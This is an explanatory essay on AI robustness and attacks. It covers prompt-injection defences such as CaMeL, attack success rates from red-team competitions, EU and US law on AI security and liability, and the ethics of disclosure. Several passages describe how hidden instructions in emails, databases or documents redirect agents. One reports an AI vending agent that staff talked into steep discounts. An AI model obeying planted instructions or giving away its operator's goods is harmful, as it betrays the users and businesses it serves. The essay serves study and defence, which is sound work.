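The company can also audit a random sample of the model's answers. If experts check 300 random inputs and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of inputs, which gives it an upper limit on $p$ for the cost model. However, an expert may mistake a subtle attack for an ordinary error. Audits also help with brittleness because they reveal ordinary errors, whereas signatures and credit card checks don't help with failures such as a model's errors in fog.

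Raff and colleagues apply this advice to eight cases, most of them from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In one, a government tax office in China used facial recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes that imitated a live person's responses. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better still, registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. Adversarial training would probably not have prevented the fraud, because the system correctly matched the faces to real people but failed to detect that those people were not present.

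Raff and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about an antivirus product from the company Cylance, for which they consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text the product associated with harmless software, and showed that malicious files containing them could pass as safe. Restricting access was not an option because Cylance sold the product to home users, so anyone could buy a copy and study it.

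Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for governments, banks, and successful companies whose models become part of other companies' products. A company that has lost its data or model to hackers may need one too, because the thieves can plan attacks with full knowledge of it. They expect the need to grow because, as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

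Their evidence that other companies can wait is weaker. They based their risk ratings partly on their own judgement, and some victims may never have noticed an attack. None of the eight cases involves prompt injection. It affects many companies that their advice would class as low-risk, because any agent that reads email or web pages reads text from strangers.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can't easily use the method for images to protect a language model against prompt injection, because the attacker can write text of any length and there is no obvious limit to train within. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends restricting agents so that once they have read untrusted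 text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. For example, an agent could still summarise a stranger's email, but the email could not make it delete files.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts this principle into practice by dividing the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts the information the program needs, but cannot use tools. The interpreter runs the program and operates the tools. It also tracks where each piece of information came from and checks a security policy before each use of a tool.

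Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the client named in a colleague's email. The privileged model writes a program that opens the email, gets the client's address from the quarantined model, finds the report and sends it. Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step to this program, such as forwarding the whole inbox, but they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The interpreter can block the message if the policy forbids sending confidential files to an address taken from an untrusted source.

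This protection doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, and completed a comparable share of tasks. Its design resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to surround a neural network with simpler parts that engineers can check. The limits also reduce the harm from some accidents, because an agent that misreads an untidy email can't delete files if its program has no step that deletes them.

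The restrictions make the agent less flexible. For example, it can't carry out a request to "do whatever this email asks", because the privileged model would have to plan its actions from text it isn't allowed to read.

CaMeL can also leak information through a gap in how its interpreter tracks private data, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out. Suppose a program changes a value only if some private fact is true. If the fact is false, the unchanged value reveals this, but CaMeL doesn't mark the value as private. A program that repeats the step could leak more than the single yes-or-no answer that most systems of this kind allow. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

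Agents that work together create another weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker who hides instructions in a database. One agent reads the database and passes the text to a second agent, which handles email. The second agent's privileged model treats the message as a trusted request, so the attacker can then change that agent's plan and obtain private information. Separating the privileged model from untrusted text protects an agent only if the agent also treats messages from other agents as untrusted.

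Some attackers don't need the agent to take any action. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested language models on industrial paperwork, such as classifying goods for customs and assessing chemical hazards. Prompt injection succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Attacks that aimed to falsify the resulting document worked best on every task, succeeding 74% to 97% of the time. Limits on tools are a poor defence against this, because the false document is the harm. A policy that stops an agent from sending a safety sheet to a stranger can't detect a wrong hazard class on it.

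### Why tests find attacks less well than faults

A fault and an attack with the same failure rate pose different risks. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in 100 uses. A tester who tries it 100 times has a good chance of seeing the mistake:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Suppose that an ordinary user meets a failure in 1% of uses, and that one attempted attack in 100 succeeds. The user's failure rate stays at 1% however often they use the system, but an attacker can keep trying until an attack works. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The attacker can then stop, because one success may be enough to steal a password or empty an account.

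To keep the risk from 100 attempts below 1%, a developer has to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test attempts with no successes. The result holds only for attackers who are no better than the testers.

That condition often fails because attackers study the defence and change their methods. Carlini demonstrated this in his talk with a defence for image classifiers that had appeared at a leading security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary images right, but its accuracy rose to nearly 100% under its designers' own attack, a sign that something was wrong with the test. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack moved the pixels in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

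He expected language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. He could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Text has no smooth scale along which an attacker can calculate the best change, so testing relies more on people trying out ideas.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, show how much test results depend on the choice of attacks. They collected attacks in a public competition and later tried a selection of the successful ones on other models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who used only the Qwen attacks would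 have missed every weakness that the competitors had found in Opus 4.5.

### Success rates for prompt injection

The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

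Despite the 0.5% success rate, participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37. For every model, successes increased roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance to attacks and scores on a difficult science test, and it could easily have been due to chance.

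Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
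| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

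Repeated attack attempts on Opus 4.5 are not independent. If they were, a success rate of 4.7% per attempt would rise to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack, while in others nearly every attempt fails and repetition adds little. Even so, a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts is far too high for an agent that handles someone's bank account.

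Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on its surroundings. It resisted every attack in restricted coding tasks, but attackers with 200 attempts usually succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface.

Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, lists resistance to prompt injection among the largest gains over Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, we could be 95% confident that attacks succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of scenarios. In an earlier round of browser tests, Anthropic let an adaptive automated attacker try each scenario 100 times, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks.

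In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. But progress has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes researchers who noted that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. They complained that the system card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

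Comparisons between developers are less reliable than comparisons between versions of one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, inserted instructions into 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade had learned by attacking Claude models, so a model from another company might resist it only because it has different weaknesses. Replaying a recorded session on a different model can also produce unexpected behaviour unrelated to the attack.

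The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how success is defined. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models from several companies without added defences. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded when the results were judged by a language model, and 15.4% when they were judged by fixed rules.

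## What do law and ethics ask of makers, attackers and researchers?

Lohn separates attacks from certification partly because societies already have laws and moral norms for dealing with attackers. Those laws and norms help only if they cover someone who fools a model without breaking into a computer, and if that person faces a real threat of punishment. The European Union's AI Act gives makers separate duties for accidental failures and attacks, while EU product liability law makes them liable to injured people in the same way for both.

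### Separate duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its technical requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The Act requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the maker.

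Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider can achieve this partly through backups. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The paragraph lists data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training.

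Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. Suppose a model misreads X-rays that have a small bright mark in one corner. On this reading, the failure falls under paragraph 4 if dust on the scanner caused the mark, and under paragraph 5 if a fraudster added it to support a false insurance claim. The image and the error are the same in both cases, so the existence of two duties doesn't show that the model has two weaknesses.

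Nolte and colleagues object that the Act "artificially splits" cybersecurity. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses a broader concept. It defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm networks, information systems or their users, which can include a flood in a server room as well as an attack by a hacker.

The boundary between the two paragraphs is also unclear. Paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks, although someone can extract private records from a model without changing its use, outputs or performance. It also lists "model flaws", which can cause failures without any attacker.

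People who talk an agent into a bad decision are also hard to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine and gave staff steep discounts when they asked. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The staff were the intended customers, so it is odd to call them unauthorised third parties, even if some deliberately took advantage. Paragraph 4 may fit better, since it mentions interaction with people. A vending machine is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the same question would arise for an agent that handles loan applications.

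The two paragraphs also set different standards. Resilience to accidents must be as great as possible, while protection against attacks must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Read literally, the standard for accidents is stricter, which would be strange for a system that attackers can harm far more than accidents can. A court might give the difference little weight, because the first paragraph of Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of both.

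A repair may also help a provider meet one paragraph of Article 15 but make the other harder to meet. Adversarial training, for example, makes a network harder to attack but can make it perform worse in fog. It also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, which Article 15 covers too. The article has no rule for balancing these requirements.

### Two headings or one

Lawmakers and researchers don't agree on whether resistance to attack is part of robustness. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives a list of risks from the EU's AI Act and lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attack separately. Similarly, the preamble to the July 2026 amendment to the Act lists poor robustness or accuracy as one risk and vulnerability to attacks by third parties as another.

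Researchers more often group both properties under "robustness". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines adversarial and non-adversarial robustness as two forms of it. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) similarly divide robustness into adversarial and natural forms in *Lost in Vagueness*. Gardhouse and colleagues also use "robustness" to include resistance to deliberate subversion when they discuss Article 15.

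How a property is tested matters more than the heading it is listed under. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, put "robustness to attacks" under technical robustness and safety but recommend checking it separately, through red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. To check resilience to other problems, they recommend extreme workloads, monitoring for changes in the data, and deliberately introduced faults.

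Tamponi and colleagues show how different the tests can be, even for similar products, by comparing two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In a kidney cancer study, the researchers attacked their model with six methods at three strengths each. In a tuberculosis study, the researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well their model separated sick patients from healthy ones before and after the attack or the switch to American images. But the tuberculosis study provides no evidence about how its model would perform under attack.

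Tamponi and colleagues argue that the right test depends on the use. A self-driving car needs protection against attacks, but an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread may not. This is reasonable, but a provider who is allowed to choose which threats are relevant has an incentive to leave out those that are expensive to defend against.

The Act separates the two properties most sharply for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, a category meant for the most capable language models. Nolte and colleagues point out that providers of these models have a duty of cybersecurity but no matching duty of robustness. This may be because robustness depends on a task, and a general-purpose model has no single task. The cybersecurity duty is also narrow, since it concerns protecting the model and the computers that hold it, for example against theft. A separate duty to evaluate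 these models includes adversarial testing, which is closer to the problem of prompt injection.

### Late standards and later deadlines

Article 15 sets no numerical limits on how much accuracy a system may lose in poor light or how often attacks may succeed. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but regulators presume that a provider who follows them has met the corresponding legal requirements.

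The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025, but when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the expected date had moved to early 2026. The only international standard on robustness that the bodies had adopted by then was a technical report that gives an overview of methods for neural networks. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which would include an attack. A planned extension covers both adversarial robustness and changes in the data. The robustness standards therefore cover attacks together with other causes of failure, which Article 15 treats in separate paragraphs, so a provider may need to use one document as evidence for both paragraphs.

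Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can work for a property that depends so heavily on context. They propose shared principles and terms for all fields, with more detailed standards for each field. Providers would also share test methods in a public collection, which the standards bodies could update faster than a formal standard. This would help especially with attacks, because a fixed list of them goes out of date as soon as attackers change their methods.

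The delay has also moved the legal deadlines. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. National Law Review reports that this amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

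| System | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so Article 15 doesn't directly bind the maker of a driverless car. The July amendment moved machinery into the same group and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements for it by August 2028.

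A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage repairs, because redesigning an old system to resist attacks might bring it under the full requirements.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products more generally. It applies to most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, except cars, medical devices and certified aviation products. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to stand-alone systems.

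Under *Recital 77* in the AI Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The maker's risk assessment has to consider weaknesses specific to AI, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The maker still has to demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately.

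This separation is stronger than the one within Article 15. A maker could prove resistance to attack under one law and resilience to faults under another, perhaps with different teams and assessors. This saves work for conventional software, but it could cause problems for a neural network if the security team adopts adversarial training and nobody retests the network in fog.

The Cyber Resilience Act also suits software that developers can patch. Makers must sell a product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and handle vulnerabilities for as long as they support it, normally at least five years. Taken literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would rule out almost every image classifier, since attackers can fool even the most robust ones on some images. The rule depends on the maker's risk assessment, so a regulator will probably accept some remaining weakness, but it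 is unclear how much.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements.

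Suppose a defect in a delivery robot lets an attacker take control of it remotely and drive it into a pedestrian, causing €100,000 of damage. Under Article 13 of the directive, the attacker's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the maker owes, so the pedestrian can claim the full €100,000 from the maker. The maker can then try to recover money from the attacker. The preamble gives a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example of when this rule applies.

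If a defect contributed to a robot hitting someone, the maker owes the victim the same amount whether the other cause was a hacker or fog. The distinction between brittleness and vulnerability to attack therefore makes no difference to the victim. An attacker's involvement does not relieve the maker of responsibility, so designers cannot rely on the law to deal with attacks for them.

The victim still has to prove a defect, which depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect. Nobody is entitled to expect brakes that a saboteur cannot drain, so the maker of an ordinary car would not be liable for that attack. People might reasonably expect a robot to ignore a stranger's commands. It is less clear whether they can expect it to recognise every doctored sign, and courts will have to decide. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific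 knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for adversarial examples as a class, which researchers have studied since 2013, but it might work for a completely new kind of attack.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If prompt injection makes an agent send someone's savings to a thief, the victim will probably need another legal basis, such as a contract or banking law.

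In the United States, liability for defective products is mostly a matter of state law. Courts are traditionally reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime, and may decide that a deliberate crime breaks the link between a maker's mistake and the harm. The main exception is a crime the maker should have guarded against, such as a burglary made possible by a lock that opens with any key.

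A dispute over stolen cars shows how this exception can apply to an easy attack. Hyundai and Kia had sold many American models without an engine immobiliser, and videos on social media showed people how to steal them. In 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss lawsuits by several cities that blamed the companies for the resulting thefts, but did not decide who was right.

It is harder to sue over an attack that hasn't happened. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by owners of Jeeps that researchers had shown could be hacked, because the owners had no evidence that they had overpaid. The regulator had nevertheless obtained a recall. So in the United States, an unexploited vulnerability may be serious enough for a recall even when owners can't successfully sue for money.

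Congress may change the law for AI. In December 2026 the news site Transformer described a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the attacker intends its actions but the developer does not, so any final text would need to specify whose intention counts.

### Is fooling a model a computer crime?

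The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. It also prohibits knowingly sending "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Penalties reach 20 years in prison. The Act doesn't make companies liable for designing vulnerable products, so it covers attackers but not brittleness.

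Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, ask whether the Act covers attacks on models. They find that a lawyer could argue either way in each of five invented cases:

| What the attacker does | Why it might be a crime | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a sound in a television advert that makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location | He sends a command to her device | The assistant accepts voice commands by design |
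| Alters stop signs near a rival's driverless car plant, causing a crash | The sign sends false information to the car | Changing what a camera sees is hardly a transmission |
| Shoplifts in make-up that fools the shop's face recognition | She misleads a computer, as in the stop sign case | She may put what she likes on her own face |
| Floods a credit-scoring system with pictures of skateboarders labelled as cautious | The group plants a hidden flaw in the system | The system invited anyone to submit labels |
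| Queries a medical model until it reveals patients' data | The company never meant to release the data | The employee had permission to query the model |

Earlier rulings support both sides. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied the Act to someone who jammed a police radio system, which suggests that a "transmission" can be something other than computer code. But in *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order triggered a win. The court did not treat this as hacking, because he had not bypassed any security measure. His method resembles the attacks on KataGo, in which the adversary wins using only legal moves. The ruling is unpublished, so it carries little weight as precedent.

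Calo and colleagues worry that a court might stretch the Act to punish someone who endangers traffic, then struggle to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to wearing make-up to avoid cameras. Unlike the shoplifter, who is a thief anyway, a traveller who does this at an airport has stolen nothing. The Act also punishes attempts, which raises the question of whether someone who alters a stop sign has tried to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

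The Supreme Court narrowed part of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a licence plate database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The court decided that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, so a bad motive isn't enough. This favours the employee who queried the medical model, because she used access she already had. It helps the person who altered the stop signs much less, because that case depends on the separate rule about causing damage.

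That rule defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that the car's information about the road has lost its integrity. The defence could answer that the camera recorded the altered sign accurately and the software ran as its developers wrote it. *Van Buren* doesn't settle this, so the question Calo and colleagues raised remains open for adversarial examples.

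The uncertainty matters most for attacks that break no other law. Altering a road sign is a crime in many places, and if a car misreads the sign and someone dies, prosecutors can use homicide law. These laws apply regardless of how the car's model works. By contrast, someone who copies a company's model by sending it unusual queries may only have broken a contract.

### When punishment deters

Even a clear law deters only people who expect it to reach them. In a simple model, a rational attacker gives up if

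$$qL > g,$$

where $g$ is the gain from the attack, $q$ the chance of conviction and $L$ the attacker's loss if convicted. Suppose the gain is $10,000. If a saboteur who has to visit the target runs a 20% risk of conviction, a penalty worth more than $50,000 to avoid is enough. If a remote attacker runs a risk of 0.1%, the penalty has to be worth more than $10 million. Both risks are invented, but they show why laws that protect a parked car may not protect an online model.

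The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers some computers outside the United States, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, also prohibits access to computers "without right". But police have to identify attackers before they can charge them, and a government may refuse to hand over its own citizens.

Robust design can make punishment a stronger deterrent by forcing attackers to try more often. Suppose each attempt carries an independent 0.1% risk of conviction. If half of all attempts succeed, an attacker needs about two and runs a total risk of roughly 0.2%. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, close to the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition, the attacker needs about 200 and the total risk rises to about 18%. The deterrent works only if someone monitors the attempts and can trace them. An attacker who owns a copy of the model can practise in private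 and use only the attack that works.

In the cost model of Raff and colleagues, deterrence reduces the number of attacks, which weakens the case for a robust model. The calculation about repeated attempts shows that deterrence and robustness can also strengthen each other. Lohn is right that attacks allow remedies that natural failures do not, but those remedies are weakest against remote attackers, who are the most likely to target an online model.

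### What ethical principles require

Official statements of AI ethics mostly group resistance to attack with other kinds of reliability. Unlike the later AI Act, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines put it under technical robustness and safety, as Nolte and colleagues note. The OECD has a single principle called "Robustness, security and safety", which requires systems to function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation also uses one principle, but it distinguishes unwanted harms, which it calls safety risks, from vulnerabilities to attack, which it calls security risks.

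These groupings are weak evidence that the two properties are the same, because a one-sentence principle has to combine many things. When Buscemi and colleagues turned the EU guidelines into a checklist, they needed separate tests. The principles do show that their writers expect makers to deal with foreseeable attacks rather than leave attackers entirely to the police.

The principles cover the people AI is used on in less detail. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Albert, Penney, Schneier and Siva Kumar argue that attacks on models can serve good ends. A protester who disguises their face from a repressive state's cameras is an attacker in the technical sense, and a defence that makes the cameras harder to fool helps the state. Attacks that reveal training data can also be useful, for instance to someone checking whether a company has used their records without permission.

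The argument about face recognition comes down to three steps:

1. A repressive state wrongs people when it identifies them in order to punish peaceful dissent.
2. People may take proportionate steps to avoid such a wrong.
3. Fooling a camera can be a proportionate step, because it need not injure anyone.

If these claims are true, attacking a model isn't always wrong. Calo and colleagues similarly expect most people to see avoiding face recognition as a reasonable way to protect privacy and liberty, and as very different from tricking a car.

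The third step needs care. An attack that stops a camera from recognising the protester affects nobody else directly, but one that makes the camera identify the protester as someone else could lead to that person's arrest. The attacker may not know which will happen, since an adversarial pattern can produce an unexpected wrong answer. The protester also takes a risk, because a pattern that worked on a test model may fail on the state's model, and unusual make-up may attract a police officer's attention.

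Developers also cannot reserve a defence for good causes. A face recognition system that resists disguises also resists shoplifters and people who use stolen identities, and once researchers publish a training method, a repressive state can use it too. Albert and colleagues take guidance from efforts to control commercial spyware, in which campaigners have pressured companies that sell to abusive governments. This approach would limit who gets a robust system instead of leaving all systems easy to fool, but it would do little about a state that builds its own.

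The argument against working on defences applies to systems that are used to wrong people, and the best remedy there is usually to stop using the system. Nobody has a comparable justification for fooling a car's pedestrian detector or a hospital's X-ray model, so in most fields it would be a mistake for researchers to stop working on defences.

Repairing brittleness in such a system has more mixed effects. If a state's cameras work badly at night, some dissidents will escape by luck, but the police may also arrest innocent people the cameras misidentify. Better performance in the dark would therefore harm some people and protect others, while better resistance to disguises mainly harms those who have chosen to hide. Even where the same training method improves both, the two improvements need separate moral assessments.

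### Disclosing flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting a vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting. The maker must:

- send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available;
- tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

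A maker that knows of an unexploited weakness doesn't have to make these reports, but it must still deal with the weakness. If the weakness is in another company's component, the maker has to tell that company. This could matter for products built on someone else's language model, because a maker that discovers a successful prompt injection may be unable to change the model.

Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, and the maker must state in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious cause. The law therefore also covers incidents without an attacker, but only if they affect the security of data or functions. A model that simply misreads photographs in poor light would not normally qualify. The AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths, involving high-risk systems, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

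Disclosing a weakness is riskier for models than for most software. When a researcher reports an ordinary bug privately, the developer can usually fix it before the researcher publishes the details. Developers often can't fix a model's weakness as quickly, as with KataGo's vulnerability to ring attacks. Without a fix, publication mainly helps attackers at first, but users can't judge the risk if the researcher stays silent. A sensible compromise is to publish the kind of weakness and how often attacks succeed, but withhold the exact inputs that work.

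A researcher also has to decide whom to tell. Attacks that succeed against Claude Opus 4.5 often work on other companies' models too, so telling only Anthropic would leave the other developers exposed. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national computer security response team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Such a report could help warn several companies.

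### Protection for testers

A tester who looks for vulnerabilities uses the same methods as an attacker and may break the same laws. Calo and colleagues point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for research. A company might threaten to sue a tester to avoid embarrassment, even if it would lose. They recommend exempting research into the resilience of AI and having the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, put pressure on makers. The agency already acts against companies with very poor security, and could treat poor resistance to known attacks on models as a similar failure.

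In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing that aims to find or fix a security flaw, avoids harm to the public, and mainly serves to make products or their users safer. But the department can withdraw the policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws.

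Copyright law is another obstacle, because it prohibits bypassing the technical locks that protect software. It has exemptions for some security research, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new one for research into bias and other untrustworthy behaviour in generative AI. It found that the researchers' main problem was companies' control over who may use their online services, rather than the copyright prohibition. The exemptions adopted in that review last until October 2027.

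A company can stop a tester by closing the tester's account, without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise would protect researchers from the companies that make it, but those companies would still have to judge who is acting in good faith.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders. It does not protect those outsiders from prosecution if they broke the law to find the vulnerability. Such protection depends on national law. Belgium, for example, introduced it in 2023 for ethical hackers who follow certain rules.

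Many of these protections apply specifically to security research. A tester who tries to make a model reveal private data fits the Justice Department's definition of it fairly well. Someone who opens hundreds of accounts to find out whether the model gives worse answers to people with unusual accents or spelling is studying brittleness, and may not be looking for a security flaw. This second tester is less likely to need protection from hacking law, because the service is meant to answer ordinary questions. But if the company's terms forbid multiple accounts or automated queries, a study of ordinary reliability can have weaker legal protection than a simulated attack.
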